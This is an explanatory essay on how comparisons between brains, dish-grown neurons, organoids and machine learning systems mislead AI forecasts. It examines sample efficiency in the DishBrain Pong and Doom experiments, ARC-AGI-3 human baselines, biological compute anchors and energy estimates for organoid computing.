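# How comparisons between brains, neural tissue and machine learning systems mislead forecasts of AI progress

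## What is being compared when a brain is measured against a machine?

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from comparisons between living and artificial systems, such as how many examples a child and a program need to learn the same thing, how much power a brain and a computer use, or how well a person and a program do on the same test. They usually reduce the comparison to a single striking ratio. For example, a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts, according to *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, while training a leading AI model takes megawatts. Writers have used such ratios to argue both that powerful AI is near and that it is almost impossible.

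### The systems and the quantities

The living system in a comparison may be a whole person, an animal's brain, or a much smaller group of cells in a laboratory dish. A neural culture is a flat layer of living neurons, usually grown on an array of electrodes that can stimulate the cells and record their pulses. An organoid is a small three-dimensional cluster of tissue grown from stem cells, in this case brain tissue. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a survey of unconventional computing materials, describes organoids as dense networks that fire spontaneously, and rates them closer to the cell structure of the human cortex than the bacteria and slime moulds it also covers. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) attributes researchers' turn to cultures and organoids partly to the surgical, immunological and ethical problems of wiring electronics into a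 living brain. Researchers also hope that living cells will use little energy and adapt well as computers. A system's substrate is the physical material it computes with, whether living neurons or silicon chips.

The machine in these comparisons is usually a trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the standard kind as layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, with connections of adjustable strength called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The first and largest stage of training a leading model uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, uses more resources each time. A claim about what "AI" consumes can refer to training or to inference.

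In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. Nobody shows it the right answers. A program learning a video game this way starts by pressing buttons more or less at random, and each press, together with what follows it, is one sample of experience. Developers also use the method to refine language models, for instance by rewarding maths solutions that a checker can confirm.

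Comparisons between these systems usually concern experience, energy, computation or task performance. Experience is whatever the learner gets to learn from: trials, words, frames of a game, hours of practice. Sample efficiency is how little of it a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, turned this into a formula:

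$$\text{sample efficiency} = \frac{1}{\text{samples needed to reach a given score on a given task}}$$

Energy is measured in joules, and the rate at which a system uses it is measured in watts. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP developers use to train a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Those gains can be large. Dorner cites a finding by Hernandez and Brown that the computation needed to match one landmark image-recognition program halved every 16 months over six years. Nobody can count arithmetic operations in a neuron, so a FLOP figure for a brain is always an estimate.

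Task performance is usually a score on a benchmark, a standard test. A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people, under specified conditions, on the test that the model takes. Human-level means equal to a human baseline, so the phrase is meaningless unless the people, the task and the conditions are named. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured people on ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, acknowledges that its averages show how a paid worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site typically performs at a given rate of pay. Paying only for correct answers or tightening the time limit might have changed those averages.

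### Five choices behind every ratio

Each of these comparisons divides a cost by an output on one side, does the same on the other, and sets the results against each other:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{cost}_1 / \text{output}_1}{\text{cost}_2 / \text{output}_2}$$

Five choices determine the numerical result of comparing a brain with a machine: the comparator, the system boundary, the functional unit, the performance target, and what each system already had before measurement began.

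A comparator is the system against which another is measured. *Life-cycle assessment of biohybrid neural computing systems*, by Anzà, Anzà and Magliaro, finds that people who claim computers built partly from living neural tissue are greener than silicon use very different comparators. Some compare the tissue with the training of the largest AI models. This makes the tissue look better by orders of magnitude, because no culture or organoid does anything such a model does. The tissue compares least favourably with neuromorphic chips, which do the most similar work and whose circuits exchange brief pulses much as neurons do. There is no convention for choosing a comparator, so authors tend to pick the one that suits their case.

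The system boundary determines which parts and resources a comparison counts. A narrow boundary around an organoid includes only the tissue and its electrodes. A wider one adds the incubator, the pumps, the amplifiers and the computers that decode the signals, and could extend to the factories that make the growth factors and the chips. The estimates that Anzà and colleagues cite put an organoid with its life support at about 75 watts per kilogram, but at about a million when the electrode array and its electronics are included. For mixed systems of tissue and silicon, *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (2026) argues that only comparisons between complete systems are relevant. The same boundary problem arises with ordinary models, since the energy counted for one answer may or may not include a share of the energy used in training.

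The functional unit is the defined piece of useful output to which an analyst assigns a cost, such as one finished task. Choosing a unit is fairly easy for silicon, but Anzà and colleagues found a drawback in every candidate for tissue. Operations can't be counted because an organoid's activity does not break down into arithmetic steps. Hours of operation don't show whether the tissue did anything, because the incubator runs regardless. Finished tasks are easy to count, but the result depends on which tasks the analyst chose. The team leans towards a combined unit, such as tasks completed per hour of life support.

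The prior knowledge and experience each side starts with are the hardest of the five to pin down. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the ARC puzzles, treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill. In simplified form, it divides skill, weighted by how far the test departs from the practice material, by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. On this account, people are born expecting the world to contain lasting objects, some of which pursue goals, and with a sense of small numbers and basic geometry. A programmer can also build knowledge of a task into a machine, which can then reach any score without learning much. Since hardly anyone can quantify prior knowledge, the paper recommends comparing only systems that start with roughly the same amount of it. Few comparisons in public debate would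 meet that standard. A language model that picks up a new puzzle from two examples has already read an enormous amount of text, and a person who does the same has years of experience from childhood. An organoid needs a long period of growth and feeding before it can compute anything.

### Two invented learners

The performance target is the level of output that both sides must reach, and changing it can reverse the verdict even when the facts stay the same. In an invented example, learner A scores 60% on a task after 50 trials and never improves, while learner B scores 20% after 50 trials, passes 60% at trial 1,000 and scores 95% after 5,000. A reaches a 60% target sooner, but only B reaches a 95% target.

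| Question | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to score 60% | 50 | 1,000 |
| Trials needed to score 95% | never gets there | 5,000 |
| Score after 50 trials | 60% | 20% |
| Score after 5,000 trials | 60% | 95% |

A is twenty times as sample-efficient as B if the target is 60%, but A never reaches 95%, so with that target its sample efficiency is zero and B is more efficient. Both statements are correct, and either could appear in a headline.

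*On the Measure of Intelligence* proposes comparing systems at a fixed level of skill that all of them can reach. Here that level can be at most 60%, so A wins. This rule makes sense for measuring learning ability, but it would serve a forecaster badly because it ignores B's later improvement to 95%.

Comparing scores after a fixed number of trials doesn't avoid the problem, as the lower half of the table shows. Dorner prefers to fix the score and count the samples, because needing twice as many samples for the same result means half the efficiency, while twice the score may not mean twice as good in any useful sense. But the measured rate of progress still depends on which score is chosen. Across 57 Atari games, Dorner estimated that the best sample efficiency doubled every 11 months when the target was the score of DQN, an early program, and every 18 months when it was the score of C51,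 a stronger successor. Over five years, these rates would give gains of about 44 times and about 10 times.

Learners like A and B are common enough that researchers have studied them. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, point out that a single summary number cannot describe two learning curves that cross, where one method is better with little data and the other with plenty. Crossing curves also make it harder to choose a learner. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) tested a selection procedure that drops the weaker learners early and gives the rest more data. The procedure almost always chose the best or second-best learner when the curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when crossings were common.

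In the best-known experiment with dish-grown neurons, neural cultures and reinforcement learning programs played a simplified game of Pong for the same fixed amount of real time (Khajehnejad, Razi and Habibollahi, 2024, *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*). This comparison corresponds to the 50-trial row of the table.

### A real ratio with its choices in the open

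ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is unusually explicit about how it compares people with machines. The test consists of small turn-based games on a coloured grid, which come with no instructions, so that the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The cost is the number of actions a player takes, and the functional unit is one completed level. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the baseline is the upper-median performer among those who finished it, for example the third best of five. If that person needed $h$ actions and the machine needed $a$, the machine's score for the level is

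$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap of 115%. A machine that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore scores 1%. Without the squaring it would score 10%. The foundation squares the ratio on purpose, to penalise clumsy solutions more heavily, but a reader who sees "1%" could easily take the machine to be a hundred times worse.

What counts as an action matters just as much. Only moves that change the game count. A machine can reason at any length, call tools or retry internally without adding to its action count, and a person's thinking isn't counted either.

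When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. Since then, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) has reported that an agent, SARBLOH, cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games and used 23% fewer actions than the human baseline on a typical cleared level. The result is real, but it doesn't show that the agent is more efficient than people. The efficiency figure leaves out the 40 levels the agent failed, and the action count doesn't include the search programs it writes to plan its route before it moves. The public games are also easier than the private ones, so the foundation keeps scores on them off its official leaderboard.

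Canaan and Togelius (2019) reviewed contests between people and game-playing programs in *Leveling the Playing Field* and concluded that no completely fair comparison exists. They are probably right, but a forecaster can accept some unfairness. A ratio that ignores computation may still help someone who wants to know whether machines can learn from few moves when moves are hard to obtain, but it is useless for predicting electricity costs.

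### How a ratio becomes a date

A comparison can enter a forecast as a threshold. The forecaster estimates some quantity in the living system and asks when machines will match it. A biological anchor is a quantity of this kind: a number taken from biology and used to guess the training compute that human-level AI needs. The forecaster then extends the growth of effective compute until it meets the threshold. If the threshold is wrong by a factor $k$, and effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the date is wrong by

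$$\frac{\log k}{\log g} \text{ years}$$

The faster effective compute grows, the less an error in the biological estimate shifts the forecast. To take invented figures again, a threshold 1,000 times too high makes the forecast three years late if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about ten years late if it doubles each year. A threshold 1,000 times too low makes the forecast early by the same amounts.

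Forecasters can also use a ratio between brains and machines to argue that AI progress has a limit, and an error in the ratio may then lead them to give no date at all. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) estimated that the human brain computes $2.7 \times 10^{13}$ times more efficiently than silicon and uses 12 watts. They multiplied these figures together, then by 3 to represent a machine that surpasses people roughly as much as people surpass chimpanzees. The result is about $10^{15}$ watts, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. This is their optimistic case, in which the machine has to surpass only one brain. They concluded that superintelligence on present-day hardware is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

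This calculation depends almost entirely on the choice of functional unit. The efficiency figure comes from a supercomputer that simulated brain tissue in fine biological detail, so the unit is one second of simulated tissue. A machine that did the same job by other means would need far less energy. Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this objection and replied that any such machine must still carry out as much computation as the brain does. They call this "our presumption", and the ceiling depends on it.

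Forecasters can also err in the other direction by missing a ceiling. Dorner warns that game-playing programs learn from simulators that supply experience quickly and almost for free, whereas a robot has to collect it slowly, at some expense and with breakages. A forecaster who assumed that robots would improve as fast as game-playing programs would predict too early a date.

The comparison may also define the event that the forecaster tries to date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines artificial general intelligence as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, so forecasting its arrival means forecasting when machines will reach some human baseline. For the same machines, that date will be earlier if the baseline is the average of hurried crowdworkers than if it is the best specialist in each field, with time to think.

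## Do neurons in a dish learn faster than machine learning systems?

In 2022, the Australian company Cortical Labs and its university partners reported that living neurons had learned to play a version of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a bouncing ball. Two years later, several of the same researchers reported that the neurons had learned from fewer rallies than three well-known reinforcement learning programs. The neurons do seem to have learned a little, but the comparison with the programs is much weaker than it looks, mainly because of what input the neurons and the programs each received and when the experiment stopped. If neurons did generally learn faster than such programs, forecasters would have some reason to think that living tissue has an ability that silicon lacks and that more computing power won't supply.

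### How DishBrain works

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, named their system DishBrain. They took cortical neurons from mouse embryos, or grew them from human stem cells, and spread about a million cells in a flat layer over a chip with some 26,000 electrodes. Nothing about such cells suits them to Pong, so the team had to decide which electrodes would carry information about the game and which would control the paddle. The game then ran as a loop:

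1. Eight electrodes in a "sensory" area stimulate the cells. The ball's height relative to the paddle determines which electrode is active. Its pulses speed up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approaches.
2. Other electrodes record the cells' own pulses in two sets of "motor" regions. Software counts these pulses every 10 milliseconds. More activity in one set moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down.
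3. When the paddle hits the ball, all eight sensory electrodes deliver the same short burst together, and play continues.
4. When the paddle misses, the electrodes stimulate the cells at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the usual voltage. After a four-second rest, a new ball sets off in a random direction.

The random stimulation is the training signal. The team took this idea from co-author Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living systems act to keep their input predictable. Because the cells receive random stimulation after a miss and predictable stimulation after a hit, they should hit the ball more often over time. The Cognitive Wonderland blog post *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* offers a simpler explanation. Connections between neurons strengthen when the same patterns of activity recur together. Random stimulation gives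 them no stable pattern to strengthen, so the network drifts towards activity that brings regular input. The Pong results fit both explanations.

The main experiment covered 399 sessions, 138 with human cells and 101 with mouse cells. The rest were controls: chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the game, and a paddle driven by computer-generated noise. Only the cultures that received information and feedback improved between the first 5 minutes of a session and the last 15.

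A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback after a miss did not learn. When silence replaced the random stimulation, the cultures did better than those with no feedback but did not improve significantly during a session. These differences are the best evidence that the cells responded to the consequences of their activity, and that stimulation alone does not explain the result.

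### Returning one ball in two

Kagan and colleagues give their significance tests in the text and the actual scores in charts. Cognitive Wonderland read the approximate scores off the charts:

| Measure | By chance or before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average hits per rally | 0.7–0.9 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Rallies with no hit at all | 50–55% | 48–50% |
| Rallies with at least three hits | 4–10% | 10–12% |

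A simple model helps to show how small this change is. If the paddle has the same chance $p$ of returning every ball, the average number of hits per rally is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Under this model, learning raised the cultures' chance of returning each ball from 44% (an average of 0.8 hits per rally) to 51% (1.05 hits). The model also predicts that a paddle with a 50% chance of returning each ball would reach three hits in 12.5% of rallies, close to the cultures' actual rate.

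The task was also very easy. The active electrode indicated whether the ball was above or below the paddle, so a program would only need to move the paddle towards the ball. Cognitive Wonderland notes that the paddle seems to move faster than the ball in Cortical Labs' videos. If so, such a program might never miss.

The cultures did not beat every control on every measure. Human cells produced significantly more long rallies than the noise-driven paddle, but not than the other two controls. Mouse cells missed the first ball about as often as a chip with no cells. In the first five minutes, human cells did worse than both the empty chips and the noise-driven paddle. Kagan and colleagues suggest that this could be poor initial control or a kind of exploration. They also did not find robust learning from one day to the next. The cultures appeared to start again in each session. The team attributes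 this to using cortical cells, which do not specialise in long-term memory.

Most of the public argument was about the word "sentience" in the DishBrain paper's title. Thirty researchers signed a letter of protest, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which set out to explain why much of the scientific community had reacted badly while the press coverage was so positive. The DishBrain team answered in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). According to that reply, the critics accused the team of overselling the work, using terms without support, leaving out earlier research, and risking an ethical debate based on a misunderstanding.

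The team replied that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, to mean responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, and that they had intended to deflate the word. They acknowledged the missing citations, blamed a lack of space, and proposed that future papers include glossaries. The original paper defines the term, but few readers would guess the definition from the title, and anyone who took the word in its ordinary sense would attribute feelings to a dish of neurons that returned half the balls. An outside scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office, described the dish's behaviour better, as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

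### Seventy rallies against three algorithms

The claim about sample efficiency matters more for forecasting than the vocabulary does. In their 2024 preprint, Khajehnejad and colleagues compared 174 sessions with human cells and 110 with mouse cells against three reinforcement learning algorithms. DQN learns to estimate how much reward each possible move will eventually bring. A2C trains one network to choose moves and another to evaluate them. PPO does much the same, but limits how far a single update can change the program's behaviour. The cultures averaged about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the team stopped the algorithms after 70 rallies, which they called episodes. They trained 150 separate networks with each algorithm.

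The cultures averaged the most hits per rally in every comparison, and only they lengthened their average rallies significantly. The team concluded that biological neurons learned faster than all the deep reinforcement learning programs.

The detailed results are more mixed. With one type of input, A2C and PPO made significantly more hits than the human cells in the first five minutes. (The team rescaled every run to 20 minutes, so a program's first five minutes are the first quarter of its 70 episodes.) With two of the three input types, all three algorithms produced more long rallies than the human cells during this period. In one of these comparisons, A2C still produced more long rallies than the human cells in the last 15 minutes.

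I would not read much into the algorithms' early lead, since the human cells had started below chance in the original experiment too. But the same poor start inflates the measure on which the human cells did best, which was relative improvement:

$$\text{relative improvement} = \frac{\text{late score} - \text{early score}}{\text{early score}}$$

Suppose one player goes from 0.7 to 1.0 hits per rally and another from 0.9 to 1.1. The first has improved by 43% and the second by 22%, even though the second played better throughout.

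### What the programs were not told

The researchers anticipated the objection that their algorithms had received the wrong kind of input. A program that learns from images needs experience to work out which pixels matter, so they also tried two simpler input designs, and intended the second to resemble the cultures' input as closely as possible. However, none of the three designs reliably supplied the ball's position relative to the paddle, which is the one fact that makes the game easy.

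| Learner | Input | Does it show the gap between ball and paddle? |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures | The ball's height relative to the paddle, and its distance | Yes, directly |
| Algorithms, image | Differences between the last two frames, each 40 × 40 pixels | Only in part, because a paddle that stays still disappears |
| Algorithms, paddle and ball | Changes in four coordinates since the previous frame | No, it shows movement but not position |
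| Algorithms, ball only | The ball's height, in one of eight bands, and its distance | No, it leaves out the paddle |

I think the most serious problem with the experiment is that the input in the ball-only design leaves out the paddle's position. A network that acts only on its current input can't steer the paddle towards the ball unless that input shows where the ball is relative to the paddle. The design's eight height bands have a similar format to the eight sensory electrodes, but the electrodes gave the ball's height relative to the paddle, while the bands gave its height on the screen.

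Khajehnejad and colleagues also ran the algorithms for 11,000 episodes, which would take about 52 hours at the cultures' pace. All three learned to keep the ball in play for much longer. This run used only the image input, so it doesn't show whether the algorithms could ever learn from the other two input designs.

Whether the cultures or the algorithms learn faster depends heavily on the stopping point. The cultures resemble learner A in the earlier invented example, and the algorithms resemble learner B. The cultures reach about one hit per rally within 20 minutes, but none has reached competent play, which the algorithms can reach with enough practice. Nobody knows how well a culture would play after 52 hours of practice, but the cultures' failure to retain much from day to day is not encouraging.

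Counting rallies is also a crude way to measure experience. After each miss, a culture had four seconds of random stimulation and four seconds of rest. Without these intervals, a 20-minute session contained about 650 seconds of play, during which the game updated roughly 65,000 times. The rally count doesn't show how many of these updates the cells could use, or how many frames each program received in its 70 episodes.

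The number of sessions can also be misleading. The team likened its 150 networks to 150 recorded cultures, but in the original DishBrain experiment the 138 human-cell sessions came from only 11 cultures. Repeated sessions with the same cells are less independent than separately trained networks.

### Which machines did the neurons beat?

Khajehnejad and colleagues call DQN, A2C and PPO "state-of-the-art", but these programs date from 2015 to 2017. Researchers have since built programs specifically to learn from less experience, and Dorner's estimates for Atari games show how quickly these improved. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that model-based programs, which learn to predict the game and use the predictions to choose their moves, may need fewer samples, but they left that comparison to future work.

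The paper's own supplement describes an active inference agent, a program built on the same theory that inspired DishBrain's training signal. The agent tracked the ball's distance, the ball's height and the paddle's height, and learned from a short memory of recent moves. With a memory of seven past steps, it matched the human cells and did better on some measures, though it did not improve significantly with a memory of three. So a conventional computer could learn this task from about as little play as the cells, given a suitable algorithm and the position of its own paddle. This makes it hard to attribute the cultures' advantage to their being made of living cells.

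The team did try to give the algorithms a fair chance by searching over learning rates, batch sizes and the amount of past play that DQN stored, and by testing networks with extra layers. None of this changed the conclusion. They accept that they could not search every combination, but argue that needing so much tuning is a weakness of reinforcement learning, since the cultures needed none.

The second half of that argument is doubtful. Kagan and colleagues refined DishBrain over three pilot studies, and average rallies grew longer as they gave the cells more information. In one pilot they used an optimisation algorithm to choose among layouts for the motor regions. The apparatus therefore needed tuning, even if the cells may not have. More tuning of the algorithms also would not make up for an input that leaves out the paddle.

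Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim in the journal version, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, which again matched the cultures to 70 training episodes. Here they connect it to the future of AI, arguing that if such simple tissue can compete with reinforcement learning, this would support the idea that scale alone won't bring machines to biological levels of performance, and that new algorithms or even a new substrate may be necessary.

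They could be right about scale, but we can't tell from this experiment. In the preprint, the algorithms trained small networks on an ordinary quad-core processor, and nobody tested whether larger or pre-trained networks would need fewer rallies. The active inference agent's performance suggests that a better algorithm can close the gap, which partly supports the first half of their conclusion but counts against the need for a new substrate.

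### Who is playing Doom?

In February 2026, Cortical Labs posted a video of neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reported that there were 200,000 neurons, that they played clumsily and that their character often died. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, had paired the cells with a standard learning algorithm after a hackathon that the company organised with Stanford University.

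Much of the system that plays Doom is silicon. An encoder, itself a neural network, converts the game's state into a frequency and strength of stimulation, according to project documentation hosted on Mintlify. The cells respond, and a decoder converts their pulses into actions such as moving, turning and firing. The learning algorithm is PPO, one of the three that the cultures had supposedly beaten at Pong. The encoder can learn what to send to the cells, whereas in the Pong experiment the researchers fixed the meaning of each electrode in advance.

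Two parts of the software could therefore be responsible for the system's performance. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) reports Cole's warning that one of them, the decoder, "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it might learn to choose actions without relying on the cells. The documentation on Mintlify gives this warning about an optional, more complex decoder, and suggests that random pulses from the developers' software kit may have caused the problem.

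Cole built in an ablation, a test in which a researcher removes or replaces one part of a system to find out whether it matters. The user can replace the cells' pulses with random ones or with zeros. Cole reports in the notes to the project's code, *doom-neuron*, that the system learned nothing in either case. The system in the video also used a very simple decoder, which chooses actions based on a weighted sum of the pulses. Together these are fairly good evidence that the decoder was not playing Doom by itself.

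The ablations leave open whether the encoder was learning. Even if the cells never learned anything, they might respond in a roughly consistent way to each kind of stimulation. The encoder could then learn which stimulation leads to which action and use the cells as a relay. Replacing the cells' pulses would still stop all learning, because it would cut the connection between the encoder and the game. The ablations therefore show that the signal has to pass through the cells, which is much weaker evidence than showing that the cells learn.

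A more direct test is to freeze the encoder and see whether play still improves. In a statement quoted by Cognitive Wonderland, the developers say that play did improve with the encoder frozen, but they give no figures. They also mention freezing only the encoder, so the decoder may have kept learning.

The trade magazine R&D World tried to check the system independently. *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) describes 451 runs on a rented graphics chip and 150 on a laptop, all without living cells. On the graphics chip, the program passed a set score in 27% of episodes when its signal was intact, 7% when the signal was random and 8% when there was none. It never killed an enemy, and doing well mostly meant surviving longer. The results varied greatly with the random starting point, and each starting point had only ten episodes.

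Buntz took the gap as evidence that the decoder was using its input, but said that a software-only test cannot confirm that living neurons learn. I would go further, because the intact signal beat the ablations in runs that had no neurons. A similar gap in the real system therefore can't be evidence that its neurons are learning. The article also doesn't explain where the intact signal came from, and the documentation on Mintlify describes the software kit's pulses as random. If the runs used that kit, they compared two kinds of random signal, and the gap needs some other explanation.

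However, Scientific American reports that the hybrid outperformed the algorithm running on its own, which would suggest that the cells contributed something. The article gives no scores and doesn't explain what "on its own" meant. If the algorithm controlled Doom directly, without the cells, beating it would be impressive. If it ran in the same system with the cells' pulses replaced, it couldn't control the game properly, and beating it would be less impressive. Cognitive Wonderland reports finding no test of direct control and suggests that the algorithm would probably do better without the cells.

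### Organoids with a software coach

A better-designed experiment used a simpler task. Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids*, connected mouse brain organoids to a simulated cart with a pole standing on it. The organoid's activity moved the cart, and the aim was to keep the pole from falling. The organoids passed a performance threshold 46% of the time when a reinforcement learning algorithm chose their training stimulation, compared with 4.5% without its guidance. Passing the threshold did not mean that they had mastered the task.

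A commenter on Cognitive Wonderland who works in the field thinks this design improves on DishBrain in two ways. The researchers delivered the training stimulation at separate times from the task, so the stimulation itself could not have been driving the play. They also identified active and connected cells before choosing where to stimulate and record, whereas DishBrain used the same layout for every culture.

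The tenfold difference, from 4.5% to 46%, is evidence that well-chosen stimulation can change what an organoid does. But the algorithm did part of the learning, because it had to discover which stimulation helped. Any count of the experience the organoid needed should include the algorithm's attempts to discover this. The figures also compare organoids with other organoids, so they are no evidence that tissue learns faster than a machine. Pole balancing is a beginner's exercise in reinforcement learning, and a short program can do it almost perfectly.

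### From the dish to a forecast

Kagan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a general intelligence built from living neurons might, in theory, arrive before artificial general intelligence, because biological systems are inherently efficient and have an evolutionary advantage. Four years later, neurons in a dish have improved slightly at Pong, played Doom at a beginner's level with a great deal of software help, and had some success at balancing a pole. Over roughly the same period, AI agents have gone from playing Atari games to clearing most of the public levels of ARC-AGI-3. The prediction has no date, so it hasn't failed, but nothing so far supports it.

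These experiments also don't form a trend that can be extrapolated, because they used different tasks, cells and amounts of software and have no common score. A forecaster would learn more from a single task repeated over several years, especially if the results showed that cultures retain overnight what they learn or that larger cultures learn better. The fair test against machines would compare the cultures with a modern sample-efficient program that receives the ball's position relative to the paddle, and it would cost little to run.

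Even a real advantage in sample efficiency might not matter much in practice. A culture has to train in real time, and Scientific American reports that Cortical Labs' current units keep cells alive for up to six months. A program in a simulator has neither limit, and its developers can copy what it has learned to any number of machines. Tissue that learned from fewer trials would be most useful for tasks where trials are scarce and can't be simulated, as in some kinds of robotics. No one has yet shown a culture outperforming a good program on such a task.

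Cortical Labs also hopes to use its cultures to test neurological drugs, by measuring how healthy and diseased cells respond while they play. This use doesn't require the cells to outperform a computer.

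## Do brains use less energy than computers for the same work?

Even if living neurons don't learn faster than programs, they might use less electricity, and companies that build computers from neurons rely heavily on that hope. The hope comes from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The best-known comparison makes the brain a million times more efficient than a supercomputer, but the two weren't doing the same task. When a person and a language model each write a page of text, the brain and the chips use similar amounts of energy, and which side uses less depends on what else the analyst counts.

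### A million to one

Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023), in *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, proposed a research programme for computing with brain organoids, and they argued for it partly on grounds of energy. They compared the brain with Frontier, a machine in Tennessee that was then the world's most powerful supercomputer. Frontier performs $1.102 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s and draws 21 megawatts. They put the brain at about $10^{18}$ FLOP/s and 20 watts. Dividing speed by power gives the number of operations each gets from a joule:

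$$\text{Frontier: } \frac{1.102 \times 10^{18}}{21 \times 10^{6}} \approx 5 \times 10^{10} \qquad \text{Brain: } \frac{10^{18}}{20} = 5 \times 10^{16}$$

The second number is about a million times the first. The brain's speed is an estimate, and other published estimates differ by orders of magnitude. An estimate of $10^{15}$ would shrink the brain's advantage to about a thousandfold. Frontier's speed comes from LINPACK, a benchmark in which a computer solves large systems of equations, and brains have never been measured on it. Smirnova and colleagues gave the brain almost the same speed as Frontier, so the speeds cancel out and the million is just 21 megawatts divided by 20 watts.

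The result reverses if the unit of work is one multiplication. The Frontier supercomputer uses about $2 \times 10^{-11}$ joules for one arithmetic operation. Even a fast person, who multiplies two long numbers on paper in one minute, uses 1,200 joules in the brain alone. Frontier is about 60 trillion times more efficient by this measure.

Smirnova and colleagues acknowledge that brains and machines perform "quite different tasks", and describe their comparisons as illustrations. But they also extend the comparisons in ways that only make sense if the tasks are the same. In 2016, they write, American data centres needed the output of 34 coal-fired plants of 500 megawatts each, while human brains could in theory provide the same storage on 1.6 megawatts, which works out at 80,000 brains. This comparison is based on the amount of data stored, but nobody can write a file to a brain and read back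 an exact copy.

They also multiply the brain's advantage in power by its advantage in learning from few examples, and conclude that a machine needs $10^{10}$ times as much energy as a person to learn a new task. Their own example implies a far smaller gap. They estimate that training AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, took $4 \times 10^{10}$ joules. An active adult's body uses about that much in ten years, and Go champions also need years of practice. The estimate covers only four weeks on 50 graphics chips, so it leaves out the experiments that preceded the training run, but even if the true total were a hundred times larger, the gap would be far smaller than $10^{10}$.

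### Moving the boundary around an organoid

An organoid can't feed itself or keep itself warm. Magliaro and Ahluwalia (2023), in *To brain or not to brain organoids*, published a reply to the proposal that estimated what these services cost. They had no measurements from organoids, so they borrowed a figure from cultivated meat, which also grows in incubators with pumps and nutrient fluid. Producing a kilogram of it takes about 55 kilowatt-hours over 30 days:

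$$\frac{55{,}000 \text{ Wh/kg}}{30 \times 24 \text{ h}} \approx 76 \text{ W/kg}$$

The brain uses 20 watts and weighs 1.4 kg, which comes to about 14 watts per kilogram. A typical organoid weighs 0.4 milligrams ($4 \times 10^{-7}$ kg), so at the same rate it would use about 6 millionths of a watt.

To use an organoid as a computer, researchers also need electrodes and electronics. Magliaro and Ahluwalia start with a recording probe that draws 36.5 milliwatts, and estimate that this is only about a tenth of what high-density recording needs. The total is then about 0.37 watts:

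$$\frac{0.365 \text{ W}}{4 \times 10^{-7} \text{ kg}} \approx 900{,}000 \text{ W/kg}$$

They round this to a megawatt per kilogram.

| System boundary | Power for 0.4 mg of tissue | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue in a living brain | 6 millionths of a watt | 14 |
| Organoid with life support | 30 millionths of a watt | 75 |
| Organoid with life support and recording electronics | 0.37 watts | about 1 million |

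In the first two rows, the organoid's figure includes its life support, but the brain's figure leaves out the body that keeps it alive. Smirnova and colleagues put the power use of a whole adult at 100 watts. Dividing all of that by the brain's mass gives 71 watts per kilogram, almost exactly the organoid's figure. The organoid's fivefold disadvantage therefore comes from the difference in what the two rows include.

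The 75 watts may still be too low for a laboratory. The meat data come from a projection of commercial-scale production in 2030, in which large batches share the heating and pumping. A laboratory incubator holding a few specks of tissue doesn't get that energy saving.

Watts per kilogram is a poor unit for this comparison. The device behind the megawatt figure draws less than half a watt, and nearly all of that goes to electronics whose consumption hardly depends on the weight of the tissue. If researchers placed an organoid ten times heavier on the same array, the figure would fall almost tenfold, even if the organoid computed nothing more. A dead organoid would give the same figure as a live one. Watts also measure the rate of energy use, so the figure doesn't account for how long the system takes to finish a task.

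### What a neuron computer draws

Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a computer that houses living neurons with their life support and electronics. In August 2026 its partners in Singapore showed a rack of 20 units. According to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, one unit draws roughly 25 watts by the company's estimate, and a full rack needs between 800 and 1,000 watts. Twenty units would need only about 500 watts, so either the rack contains other equipment or a full one holds more units.

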